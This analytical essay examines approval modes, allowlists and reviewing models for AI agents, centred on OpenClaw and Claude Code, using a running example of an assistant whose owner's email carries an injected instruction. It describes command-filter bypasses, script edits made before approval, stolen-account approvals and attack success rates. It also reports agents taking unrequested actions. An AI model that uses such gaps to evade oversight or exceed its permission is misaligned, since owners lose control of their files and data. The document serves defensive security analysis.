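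The claim is therefore wrong in general, though a better model leaves less for the other controls to catch. OpenClaw now describes the choice of model as the first and cheapest layer of defence, and advises owners to keep hard limits on anything whose consequences they "would not accept on a bad day". Mara can reasonably rely on a strong model to ignore the supplier's instruction when the worst possible result is a misleading summary. If the same run could send her invoices to a stranger, she needs a check whose result doesn't depend on how the supplier words his email.

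## What an approval covers

A person's approval can serve as that check if the software can determine exactly what the person agreed to. An approval, strictly defined, is consent to one exact action in one exact state. When Mara approves backup.py, she agrees to let this command run once, in this directory, with the script as it is now. OpenClaw's exec approval, which *Exec approvals* describes in detail, is meant to hold the assistant to those terms.

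People also give broader kinds of consent:

| What Mara does | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the gateway | No particular command; it establishes who she is | When she logs out |
| Agrees to a goal, such as "Keep my documents safe" | Whatever steps the model thinks will achieve it | When the model considers the task done |
| Gives a standing permission | Every command that matches a rule | When she removes the rule |
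| Approves a request to run backup.py | That run | After the run, or when the request expires |

Suppose Mara writes "Run backup.py". The model still writes the command, and it could choose another directory or add arguments because of something it read in an email. Her message is therefore a request, not an approval. According to the advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent must first submit the command, and the machine that would run it then determines whether it needs approval. An answer counts only if it carries the ID of a pending request, so Mara's "yes" doesn't count as approval if the model just asked in the chat whether to go ahead.

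An exec approval also covers only shell commands, so the model can send the invoice folder through a messaging tool without an exec approval. OpenClaw has separate approvals for plugin actions, and these requests can show how many people would receive a message, who they are, and whether they are outside the organisation. The component that requests the approval supplies these details, so the channel doesn't have to infer them from the model's text.

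### Two policies and five modes

Before asking anyone, OpenClaw compares a command with two policies. The requested policy is part of the gateway's settings, and the host policy is stored for the machine that would run the command. Each policy has a permission level and a prompting level, which run from low to high:

Permission: deny < allowlist < full
Prompting: off < on a miss < always

A miss is a command that matches nothing on the allowlist. If the requested policy has levels P₁ and A₁ and the host policy has levels P₂ and A₂, the result is

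P = min(P₁, P₂) and A = max(A₁, A₂).

When the gateway's settings and the host policy differ, the stricter one applies, according to the June 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. If the gateway's settings permit everything without a prompt but the host policy always requires one, Mara gets a prompt for every command. The current edition adds an exception for sessions with full permission, which only an administrator can grant. Commands from these sessions can skip the host policy when they run on the gateway's own machine.

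The second policy is most useful when the gateway and the node are separate machines. If Mara rented a server for her gateway, a careless change to the server's settings would not loosen the policy on her home computer. An operator with enough authority could still edit the home computer's policy through the gateway, so the second policy protects her better against mistakes than against a stolen administrator's token.

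Owners usually choose one of five modes, which OpenClaw's *Permission modes* defines as combinations of these levels.

| Mode | A command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Allowlist | Runs | Doesn't run, and nobody gets a prompt |
| Ask | Runs | Waits for a person's answer |
| Auto | Runs | Usually goes to a reviewing model, which can allow it once, refuse it or ask a person |
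| Full | Runs | Runs |

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the blog post that introduced auto mode, lists what the reviewing model receives: the command and its arguments, the working directory, the names of environment variables, the host, and an analysis of the command's structure. At first, the reviewer could allow only low-risk commands, but it can now allow medium-risk ones too. OpenClaw asks a person if the reviewer fails or can't decide or, on the gateway, if it refuses three times in a row.

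The reviewer can use a stronger model than the assistant does. But the listed material doesn't include the conversation, so the reviewer has to judge whether a command looks dangerous without knowing whether Mara wanted it. A command that copies her documents to another disk looks the same whether she or Jonas asked for it.

### How backup.py gets approved and run

Suppose Mara has chosen ask mode and backup.py isn't on her allowlist. OpenClaw describes roughly these steps for a command on a node:

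1. The model calls the command tool with "python backup.py".
2. The node prepares a plan containing the exact arguments, the working directory, any changes to the environment and, where possible, the location of the Python program. It also identifies backup.py as the script and records its contents.
3. The gateway stores the plan with an approval request and sends the request to Mara.
4. Mara chooses "once", "always" or "deny". If she doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request expires and, by default, the command doesn't run.
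5. If she approves, the gateway sends the stored plan to the node.
6. The node checks the current policy and the script again, and runs the command only if both checks pass.

The stored plan prevents the assistant from asking Mara to approve one command and then running another. In June, the gateway rejected a run if the command, directory or session had changed since the request. It now ignores those changes and uses the stored values, though it still rejects a run if the environment has changed. Ignoring changes avoids failures over harmless differences, but it makes attempts to alter a run less obvious.

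The node also has to deal with changes to the script, because the same command can do something entirely different after an edit. The check-to-use gap is the interval between approving an action and running it, in which the thing approved can change. Let F(t) be the contents of backup.py at time t. If the node records the script at t₀ and checks it for the last time at t₁, it runs the command only if

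F(t₁) = F(t₀).

The result of an edit therefore depends on when it happens.

| When someone edits backup.py | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the node records it | Mara's approval applies to the edited script |
| While she is deciding | The node refuses to run it, even if she approves |
| After she approves, but before the last check | The node refuses to run it |
| Between the last check and the start | The edited script may run |
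| After Python has read it | The edit has no effect on this run |

If Mara approves a command at noon and somebody changes the file before the last check, the node rejects the command. The assistant then has to request approval for the new version. An attacker could still change the file just after the last check, but would have only a moment to do it instead of up to half an hour.

An edit made before the approval request is a bigger problem. Suppose the supplier's email gets the assistant to change backup.py at 11:50, and the assistant asks to run it at noon. The script doesn't change again before it runs, so every check passes. OpenClaw's Mac approval panel shows the command, its directory and, if the user asks for it, the location of the program. If Mara approves from those details without opening the script, she consents to contents she hasn't read. The comparison detects only changes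 made after the request, so it can't confirm that the script is still the one she wrote.

When a node records an approval, it has to include everything it will use to run the command, and handle that information the same way in both steps. Before version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw handled environment variable names differently when it recorded an approval and when it ran the command. According to OSV, some variables were missing from the approval but still took effect, so an attacker could change how an approved command ran. The developers fixed this by making both steps handle the names the same way.

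### What a script loads

Most scripts depend on more than one file. Mara's backup.py might import a helper file, read the destination disk from a settings file, and start a separate program to compress her documents. OpenClaw tries to record only one script file. If someone changes the destination in the settings file after Mara approves, the check still passes because backup.py is unchanged, but her documents may end up on a disk that other people can read.

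OpenClaw also checks the programs that a command starts. For programs in protected locations, it checks only where they are, and for programs that someone could overwrite, it checks their contents too. This catches an attacker who puts a different program called "python" where the computer will find it first. However, when a person approves a command on a remote node and the command runs other programs through a shell, the node begins checking those programs only after the approval arrives, so it can miss a program that someone replaced during the wait.

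OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if it can't identify exactly one script file. This includes commands that name several files ambiguously and many that start a project's predefined tasks. The precaution is sensible, but it depends on what OpenClaw can identify from the command. A command that runs backup.py passes even if that script loads twenty other files, although a command that names two scripts may be refused.

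Recording every file in advance would be difficult because a script can choose what to load while it runs. Some of its input also has to change. For example, a backup would be useless if the approval became invalid whenever Mara edited a document. A developer could package the script with fixed versions of its helper files so that the approval covered more of its code, but the script would still read new data and might contact other computers.

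The maintainers call the file check "best-effort" and recommend a sandbox when an owner needs a strong boundary. They also acknowledge in the security notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* that interpreters and changing dependencies can alter what a reviewed script does. An approval doesn't limit what a script can do once it starts. If Mara approves a script that can delete files, it can delete any file that her account or the sandbox lets it delete.

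### When "always allow" becomes a rule

If Mara chooses "always", she approves the current run and creates a standing permission for later ones. After that, she consents only by leaving the rule in place. If the command runs every night, her one decision covers 365 runs in the following year.

The risk of an "always" approval depends on how much of the original action the rule records. In the code that Suwansathit and colleagues examined, "always" saved the location of the approved program. If Mara chose "always" for "python backup.py", meaning to allow only her backup, a rule that recorded only the program would let the assistant run any Python script, and so do almost anything.

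Version 2026.8.1 narrowed the rule to the exact arguments and working directory. It also deactivated older saved approvals that lacked a directory, so owners have to approve those commands again. This is inconvenient, but otherwise the old, broader rules would have stayed in effect after the fix.

Even the narrower rule can cover more than Mara considered. A saved entry can record the program and its arguments but not the contents of a script, so if OpenClaw offers "always" for a script and she accepts, the rule can still match after the script changes. OpenClaw doesn't offer this choice for every command, and an owner who sets prompting to "always" still gets a prompt when a saved rule matches.

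The rules are stricter for scheduled tasks. OpenClaw links the permission to the agent, the task's configuration, and the exact command, directory and environment. If Mara changes the task, she has to approve it again, even if she changes it back. She can pause and resume the task without approving it again. The permission lasts until she revokes it, unless she gives it an expiry date, and she can see how often the assistant has used it.

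OpenClaw won't give a scheduled task a standing permission for a command whose script can change. An owner's nightly backup that uses such a script would therefore need a new approval each time, and it would fail if no approval app were connected when it ran. To avoid this, she could write an allowlist entry by hand, but that would be a looser permission because the entry wouldn't record the script's contents.

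"Always" can be much broader for other tools. In some sessions that use Codex, OpenClaw can save a permission for a tool on an outside server. That permission lets one agent use one tool on one server with any arguments. If the tool publishes web pages, Mara might approve one harmless page and thereby permit every later page, including one that contains her invoices. The button should show which details the rule doesn't check.

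### Why filtering commands by their text fails

An allowlist filter has to identify which program a command will run and what the command will make that program do. The filter reads the command first, then the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, reads it again before running anything. If they interpret it differently, the filter may approve one action and the shell may carry out another.

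The command filter accounts for 77 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories. The first three rows below show flaws that Suwansathit and colleagues looked at closely, all of which the developers fixed between 22 and 24 February 2026. The fourth row shows a flaw that GitLab lists in OpenClaw's rules for a few simple text tools.

| Type of failure | What the filter missed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Different division of the text | The shell joined pieces of text that the filter had read separately, which revealed another command | Treat such text as unreadable and don't match it |
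| One program inside another | The filter recognised a program that could start many others | Identify the inner program, or save no rule |
| Shortened options | The filter blocked an option's full name, but the program accepted an abbreviation | Work out the full name first, and reject unknown or ambiguous options |
| Later expansion | The shell replaced part of an argument after the filter had checked it | Pass the argument to the program as literal text |

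The original filter covered only a fixed set of programs inside other programs, so the developers had to write a new module to fix the problem. Another advisory (OSV, 2026) concerns a similar mismatch over programs that start other programs. The fix in version 2026.2.23 also made the filter reject short options it didn't recognise.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the large number of command-filter advisories to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify what it will do. The three advisories they examine closely support this explanation but can't establish it for all 77. Later repairs make it more convincing, since the release notes for version 2026.8.1, published six months after those fixes, list further problems with shortened options, line breaks and commands hidden behind other programs.

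The researchers recommend a filter that interprets commands as the shell would. That would help, but the filter would also have to know how each permitted program reads its options, which could change with a software update. OpenClaw has partly taken another approach by accepting fewer kinds of text. For example, its allowlist rejects commands that insert another command's output. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* adds that it can run some chains of commands from a fixed plan, and that it refuses commands for which it can't establish the necessary checks.

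This makes errors safer, because a command that the filter can't interpret triggers a prompt or is refused instead of running. But it also stops some harmless commands, and Mara may respond by adding broad rules to her allowlist.

Even a filter that always identified the right program couldn't determine everything the program would do. If Mara allows Python, she can predict very little about the next script from the program's name. OpenClaw has a setting that requires a review when someone puts Python code directly into a command, but it is off by default. Removing the assistant's file-writing tool doesn't make its commands read-only either, because a shell command can also write files.

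### The no-prompt default

These approval checks don't help if the assistant never needs approval. In September 2026, OpenClaw called its no-prompt default for a single trusted operator "intentional UX" (user experience). According to the current documentation, commands on the gateway or a node still default to "full" permission with prompting "off", while commands in a sandbox default to "deny".

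OpenClaw's developers have long known that this mode doesn't suit everyone. In May, an earlier edition of *Exec approvals* called it "YOLO", short for "you only live once", and said it applied unless the owner chose something stricter. By July, *Permission modes* recommended auto mode for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default", although it wasn't the actual default. When the developers introduced auto mode, they wrote, "We are not changing the default today", but said they would consider changing it for more users if the mode proved useful.

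There are good reasons for a no-prompt mode. Mara can already run any command on her own computer, so asking her to confirm each one may add work without giving her any new power. An assistant that waits for her approval can't finish a long task while she sleeps. Some people run OpenClaw on a separate machine that contains nothing valuable, where a bad command would do little harm. Changing the default could also break existing scheduled tasks, because a task that needs approval fails when no approval app is connected.

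But the first reason holds only if the command reflects what Mara wants, and it may have come from the supplier's email instead. OpenClaw itself advises assuming that outsiders can manipulate the model, which is hard to reconcile with letting the model run any command on a computer full of private files. The default also covers runs that Jonas starts, unless Mara has restricted his tools.

OpenClaw accepts part of this criticism. In its post on auto mode, it calls running without approval prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and says this is useful only in environments that are already trusted. A home computer whose assistant reads email from strangers is not a trusted environment.

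A better default would depend on what the assistant can access. OpenClaw could keep the no-prompt mode for sandboxes and dedicated machines, and start new installations on personal computers in ask or auto mode. Existing owners could keep their settings, so their scheduled tasks wouldn't stop. Auto mode would interrupt Mara less than ask mode, but the announcement gives no error rates for auto mode's reviewer, so it's hard to know how much protection she would lose by choosing it.

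### Approval modes in other agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. It covers the software around each model, including how that software handles permission to run commands. The systems in the table differ in what they do before asking a person and in what protection remains if they don't ask.

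| System | How it handles commands |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Applies fixed rules, then uses a model to classify the action, then asks a person if necessary |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Applies rules that allow, prompt or forbid, and can send a request to a reviewing model called Guardian; a sandbox also restricts the command |
| OpenCode | Analyses the command's structure and applies permission rules, with no sandbox behind them |
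| Hermes (Nous Research) | Keeps some command restrictions even when the user turns prompts off |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Limits cost and the number of steps |
| OpenClaw | Applies an allowlist and can ask a model or a person, but runs commands without prompts by default |

In April, the researchers described Codex as having no reviewing model, unlike Claude Code. By July, both combined fixed rules with a model's judgement and a further safeguard. OpenClaw's auto mode follows the same pattern, and its developers name Guardian as the precedent. This convergence shows that developers find the arrangement practical, but not how many harmful commands the reviewing models catch.

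Guardian receives a shortened version of the conversation along with the planned action. This may help it tell whether the user asked for the action, which OpenClaw's reviewer can't learn from the command alone. But the conversation can also contain the supplier's instruction, which could then influence Guardian as well as the first model. If Guardian takes too long or returns an answer in the wrong format, Codex treats this as a refusal.

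Codex also lets people include examples in a rule of commands it should and shouldn't match, and it checks these examples when it loads the rule. This check would catch a rule that accidentally permitted too much, but not a command that the filter and shell interpreted differently, unless someone had included that command as an example. OpenCode's structural analysis deals more directly with how a command divides into parts, but it can't predict everything a permitted program will do.

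The systems also differ when nobody can answer. Claude Code refuses any background agent request that would need a person's approval. OpenClaw also refuses by default when it needs an approval and can't reach anyone, but its standard settings usually don't require one, so the two products can behave very differently overnight.

The study is more reliable as a guide to these designs than as a complete inventory. It lists OpenClaw as having no sandbox, although Suwansathit and colleagues describe its optional Docker containers. Its account of Claude Code relies on a circulated copy of the source code, and Anthropic may have changed the product since.

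Anthropic states that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules and that instructions to the model can't change what those rules allow. Its page on permission modes adds that rules forbidding an action apply even in the mode that skips prompts. An owner can therefore turn off prompts for routine commands and still block a few actions outright. OpenClaw's tool denials also take priority over permissions, but denying the command tool would block Mara's backup along with every other command. A rule against particular commands would be more convenient for her, though it would still have to match those commands by their text.

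## Who approves, over which channel, and how well

In ask mode, backup.py doesn't run until somebody answers the approval request. Mara can choose where OpenClaw sends these requests, but separate rules determine who may answer them. Someone who is allowed to answer can still make a bad decision.

### How a request reaches a person

The gateway sends each request to the operator apps connected to it, such as the Control UI in Mara's browser. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, she can also have it forward requests to the chat conversation the command came from, to other conversations she lists, or to both. She answers by pressing a button, if the channel supports buttons, or by typing "/approve" with the request's ID and her decision.

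Who may answer an approval request depends on the channel. Telegram and Discord use a list of approvers, which Mara can fill in. If she doesn't, OpenClaw takes the approvers from the command owner setting. Telegram's list identifies people by account number, not username. Microsoft Teams is less strict and lets anyone who may use the assistant's commands in a conversation answer the requests that arise there.

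Plugin actions and shell commands can have different lists of approvers. On Slack and Matrix, OpenClaw takes plugin approvers from the allowlist of people who can use the assistant. If Mara put Jonas on that list so that he could chat, she may also have let him approve plugin actions, which can include sending a message to outsiders. For her invoices, who can approve plugin actions matters more than who can approve backup.py.

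### When nobody can answer

If no app or chat can receive a request, OpenClaw applies a fallback setting, which blocks the command by default. Mara can instead set it to run commands that match her allowlist, or to run every command. If the fallback blocks a command or a request expires unanswered, the gateway notifies the assistant that the command didn't run, so it doesn't keep waiting for a result.

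If the fallback is to run everything, an injected command that arrives at night, while the owner's approval app is closed, will run without anyone seeing the request. OpenClaw's shortcut for switching off prompts also sets this fallback, so an owner who later turns prompts back on should check that it isn't still set.

Blocking has a price too, since Mara may learn that a nightly backup never ran only when she needs it.

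### Lena, Jonas and a stolen account

Suppose Mara asks for the backup in the group chat. On Telegram, the approval request goes by default to her direct messages, where Lena can't see it. If Mara has chosen to show requests in the group as well, Lena can read the full command, which may contain a file name or an address that Mara would rather keep private. Lena can't approve it because her account isn't on the list, but she can write "That's fine, I asked for it" underneath, and Mara may believe her.

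OpenClaw handles a few owner-only commands, such as "/diagnostics", more carefully. It sends both the approval request and the result to the owner privately, on another channel if necessary, and posts only a short acknowledgement in the group. Other toolkits leave more to the developer. For example, Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat bots, lets a developer name who may answer a request posted in a thread, and recommends doing so for anything consequential.

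If Jonas asks for the backup in his own Telegram chat and then tries to approve it, OpenClaw rejects his answer. The request goes to Mara instead, because the person who asks for an action doesn't have to be an approver. On Teams, Jonas can approve the backup himself if he is allowed to use commands. The prompt might still alert him to a command he hadn't asked for, but Mara has no say unless she withholds the commands from him on Teams.

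A stolen account is harder to deal with. If an attacker takes over Mara's Telegram account, his messages arrive under her account number, so he can ask for the invoices, receive the approval request and answer it. Sending the approval requests to another channel doesn't stop him, because OpenClaw still accepts "/approve" from a listed Telegram approver. He would need the request's ID, but the command tool returns that ID to the model, so he could ask the assistant for it.

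Mara could remove her everyday account from the approvers and answer prompts only from her browser or a second account. But if the stolen account is also the command owner, the thief can change the settings and use a command to turn off prompts for the current session. A stricter policy stored on her home computer normally still applies to that session. A separate approval device protects her fully only if the account she chats from cannot change the approval rules.

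| Situation | Approval in the same chat | Approval on a separate device |
|---|---|---|
| Lena is in the group | She may see the command | She sees nothing |
| Someone steals Mara's chat account | He can approve his own requests | He can't approve, unless the account can also change the settings |
| Mara is on a train | She can answer from her phone | She can answer only if she has the device with her |
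| The supplier's email causes the command | Mara has to notice | Mara has to notice |

An approval channel is separate from the messaging channel only if a single theft doesn't give an attacker access to both. An approval app on the phone Mara uses for Telegram protects her from someone who has learned her Telegram password, but not from someone holding the unlocked phone.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, keeps approvals separate from chat. The owner chats with the assistant over Telegram, but requests to contact an unlisted internet address appear in a terminal program. Someone who stole the Telegram account could give the assistant tasks but couldn't approve a new destination for the results. The drawback is that the owner must go to the terminal or have some way to reach it remotely.

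### Claude Code's channels

Anthropic has added chat to Claude Code, and its design gives approvers simpler and broader authority. Anthropic calls the plugin that connects a session to an outside service a "channel", and its preview includes plugins for Telegram, Discord and iMessage. The plugin runs on the same machine as Claude Code and passes messages into an already open session.

Pairing works much as it does in OpenClaw, except that Mara approves the code in her Claude Code session and the plugin keeps the allowlist. Anthropic tells owners to lock the list after pairing so that only their own account gets through. The plugin silently drops messages from everyone else. On iMessage, texts from the owner's addresses pass without pairing. The owner must also switch the plugin on for each session, and on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans an administrator must first allow channels for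 the organisation.

Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes how an approval request travels to chat and back:

1. Claude Code opens a dialog in the terminal and gives the request an ID of five letters.
2. The plugin sends the request and the ID to the chat.
3. The person replies "yes" or "no" with the ID.
4. The plugin recognises this as a decision and passes it to Claude Code without showing it to the model. Claude Code applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

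The terminal dialog stays open, and the first answer from either the terminal or the chat counts. The ID keeps a late "yes" from approving the wrong request. It has five letters, and Anthropic leaves out "l", so there are 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible IDs. If an ID repeats within a session, Claude Code ignores chat replies with that ID and accepts an answer only at the terminal.

The plugin relies on its allowlist, not the IDs, to establish who is replying, and everyone on the list can approve. Anthropic states this and advises owners to list only people they trust with that power. If Mara added Jonas so that he could ask about her holiday photos, he could also approve commands on her computer. Because the first answer counts, his "yes" from Telegram would take effect even if she was about to answer "no" at the keyboard. OpenClaw avoids this with a separate list of approvers on Telegram, but that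 gives owners one more setting to get right.

In Claude Code, a few decisions can be made only in the terminal, including whether to trust a new project and whether to connect a new tool server. Both affect many later actions. If nobody answers an ordinary request, an interactive Claude Code session keeps waiting, whereas OpenClaw stops waiting after half an hour.

Anthropic has also changed what the approver sees. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code cut the preview of a tool call to about 200 characters, so the preview could omit the harmful part of a long command. It now sends up to 3,500 characters of each field. If a field is longer, it sends the beginning and the end and states how much is missing. It also neutralises invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text, since either could disguise a command as a different one. Even with these changes, a request can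 misdescribe the action to be approved.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier post from the company put the figure at 93 percent. Users reject plans far more often, turning down 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for a whole task.

Anthropic thinks that many people click through the prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, a the share of harmless actions that a person approves, and m the share of harmful ones. The overall approval rate is then

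a(1 − h) + mh.

If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who rejects only the harmful ones approves 99.9 percent, almost the same as someone who approves everything. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The difference in approval rates between plans and prompts doesn't prove it either, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach.

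The settings people choose are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed any shell command and another 43 percent who allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all prompts. So as people keep using the tool, more of them set it up so that they don't see the prompts at all.

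### Controlled studies of approval

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

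Anthropic had a model review the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers approved 800 of those. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, about 5 percent, so adding this kind of human review to the model's would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than Mara has, because the files weren't theirs and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Unless the research company timed the test at random, the decline over a session may also be partly because the people who had already seen 50 prompts were the fast clickers. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the catch rate was only 13.6 percent, so careful human review would still look uncommon even if the results were considerably biased.

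Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people more like Mara, with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

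| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until an action came up, and then they usually approved it. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to it.

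The result also casts some doubt on fatigue as the usual explanation for poor approval decisions. The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, so people made the final decision in that group too. They saw eight fewer prompts than the first group but decided no better. Fatigue probably matters little over 18 prompts, and people may approve an action because it sounds helpful. Every participant in the third group who saw the request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many real users would welcome the call.

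That makes Yan's measure stricter than a measure of harm. The study also put no real money or data at stake, and its assignment wasn't fully random because Yan later added people to the third group alone. Even so, Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. They saw few prompts, and each one described a consequence in plain language, such as an amount or a recipient. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the prompts caused the gap, but the comparison gives Mara a reason to prefer a request that reads "Send 14 invoices to an address you have never used" over one that shows a command. She can also keep prompts rare, for example by letting routine commands run in a sandbox.

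### Automatic reviewers

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to offer review by another AI model as the only alternative to constant prompts. OpenClaw's auto mode works this way for commands that aren't on the allowlist. Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default on several plans in August, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan.

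Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode doesn't review read-only tools or edits to files inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that labels each action as allowed or blocked. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons through the case before making the final decision.

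The classifier receives the user's messages and the planned actions, but not Claude's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It doesn't receive tool results either. If the supplier's email leads the assistant to send the invoices, the classifier receives Mara's request for a summary and the attempt to send, but not the email. Anthropic's design falls between OpenClaw's reviewer, which receives none of the conversation, and Codex's Guardian, which may also receive the supplier's words. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether an address came from Mara's records or from the email.

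The design also assumes that user messages come from someone entitled to give orders. A coding session usually has one user. If Jonas and Mara shared a session, such a reviewer might treat Jonas's request for the invoices as permission to send them, unless the software labeled each message with its sender.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason, and Claude can try a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide. In auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside the very broad rules that many users had written, because the commands they cover would otherwise skip the classifier.

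### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
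| 1,000 invented data leaks | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an assistant takes N actions, of which H are harmful. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a share α of the harmless actions and misses a share β of the harmful ones, then

harmless actions blocked = α(N − H),
harmful actions that run = βH.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful (H = 10, N = 10,000), and the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions (α = 0.004) and misses 17% of harmful ones (β = 0.17). On average, the reviewer then blocks about 40 harmless actions, stops about 8 harmful ones and lets 1.7 harmful ones run.

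| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Person (1,053-tester study) | Not reported | 8.6 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts (same study) | Not reported | 9.5 |
| August auto mode (same study) | Not reported | 1.1 |
| First stage alone (52 cases) | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages (52 cases) | 40 | 1.7 |
| Both stages (invented leaks) | 40 | 0.6 |

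The second stage removes about 809 false alarms and lets one more harmful action through. Only about one in six of the 48 actions that the complete system blocks is harmful, but a person who checked those 48 would find a harmful action far more often than someone who checked all 10,000, and might stay more alert.

These numbers are rough. With only 52 cases, chance alone means that the true miss rate could lie anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Retries matter as well. If Claude kept pursuing the same harmful end and each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the chance that one succeeded before the third refusal in a row would be

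1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier will probably refuse the same command twice, but the limit on refusals is clearly doing some work.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up some code, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The classifier could make the same mistake with a request like "Sort out the invoices". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

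Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it said that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. Both statements can be true because the August comparison was with the way people usually review commands. Someone who read every command closely might well do better than the classifier, but the study of testers found that few people did.

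The other August evidence varies in quality. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, which makes the improvement more credible. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

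In a third test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test provides stronger evidence for OpenAI's Codex, whose automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent, a drop of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

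None of these rates can replace the missing rates for OpenClaw's auto mode, because its reviewer receives different information and the owner may run it on a different model.

### A human-in-the-loop test without people

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, built an approval layer for OpenClaw and tested it in attacks on six models. For each tool call, the layer first checks a list of safe operations, then assesses what the call is meant to do, compares it with known attack patterns, and checks whether it stays inside the sandbox. (The paper gives the number of patterns as 35 in one place and more than 55 in another.) The layer then rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under the strict policy used in the test, anything rated medium or above needs a person's approval, and an unanswered request counts as refused.

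The researchers ran 47 attacks with and without the layer. The attacks included disguised commands, instructions hidden in files, and attempts to read files outside the assistant's working folder.

| Model | Stopped without the layer | Further attacks stopped by the layer | Stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 47 | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 of 47 | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 of 47 | 8 | 65.9% |
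| Kimi K2.5 | 13 of 47 | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 47 | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 of 47 | 1 | 19.1% |

Across the six models, the layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that got past the model, or 11.5 percent, which suggests a weaker effect than Shan and colleagues' conclusion that it significantly hardens the system. It helped least with DeepSeek V3.2, where Mara would need it most, and 38 of 47 attacks on that model still succeeded. An attacker could defeat the layer by splitting an attack into several harmless-looking steps, because it judged each call separately. DeepSeek also carried out all three attacks that used encoded commands.

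The test set contains only attacks, so the results can't show how often this layer would interrupt Mara's backup. A layer that blocked every tool call would score 100 percent and be useless to her. Some of the 47 test cases are attacks only if the wrong person asks, as in Wang and colleagues' test of dangerous commands.

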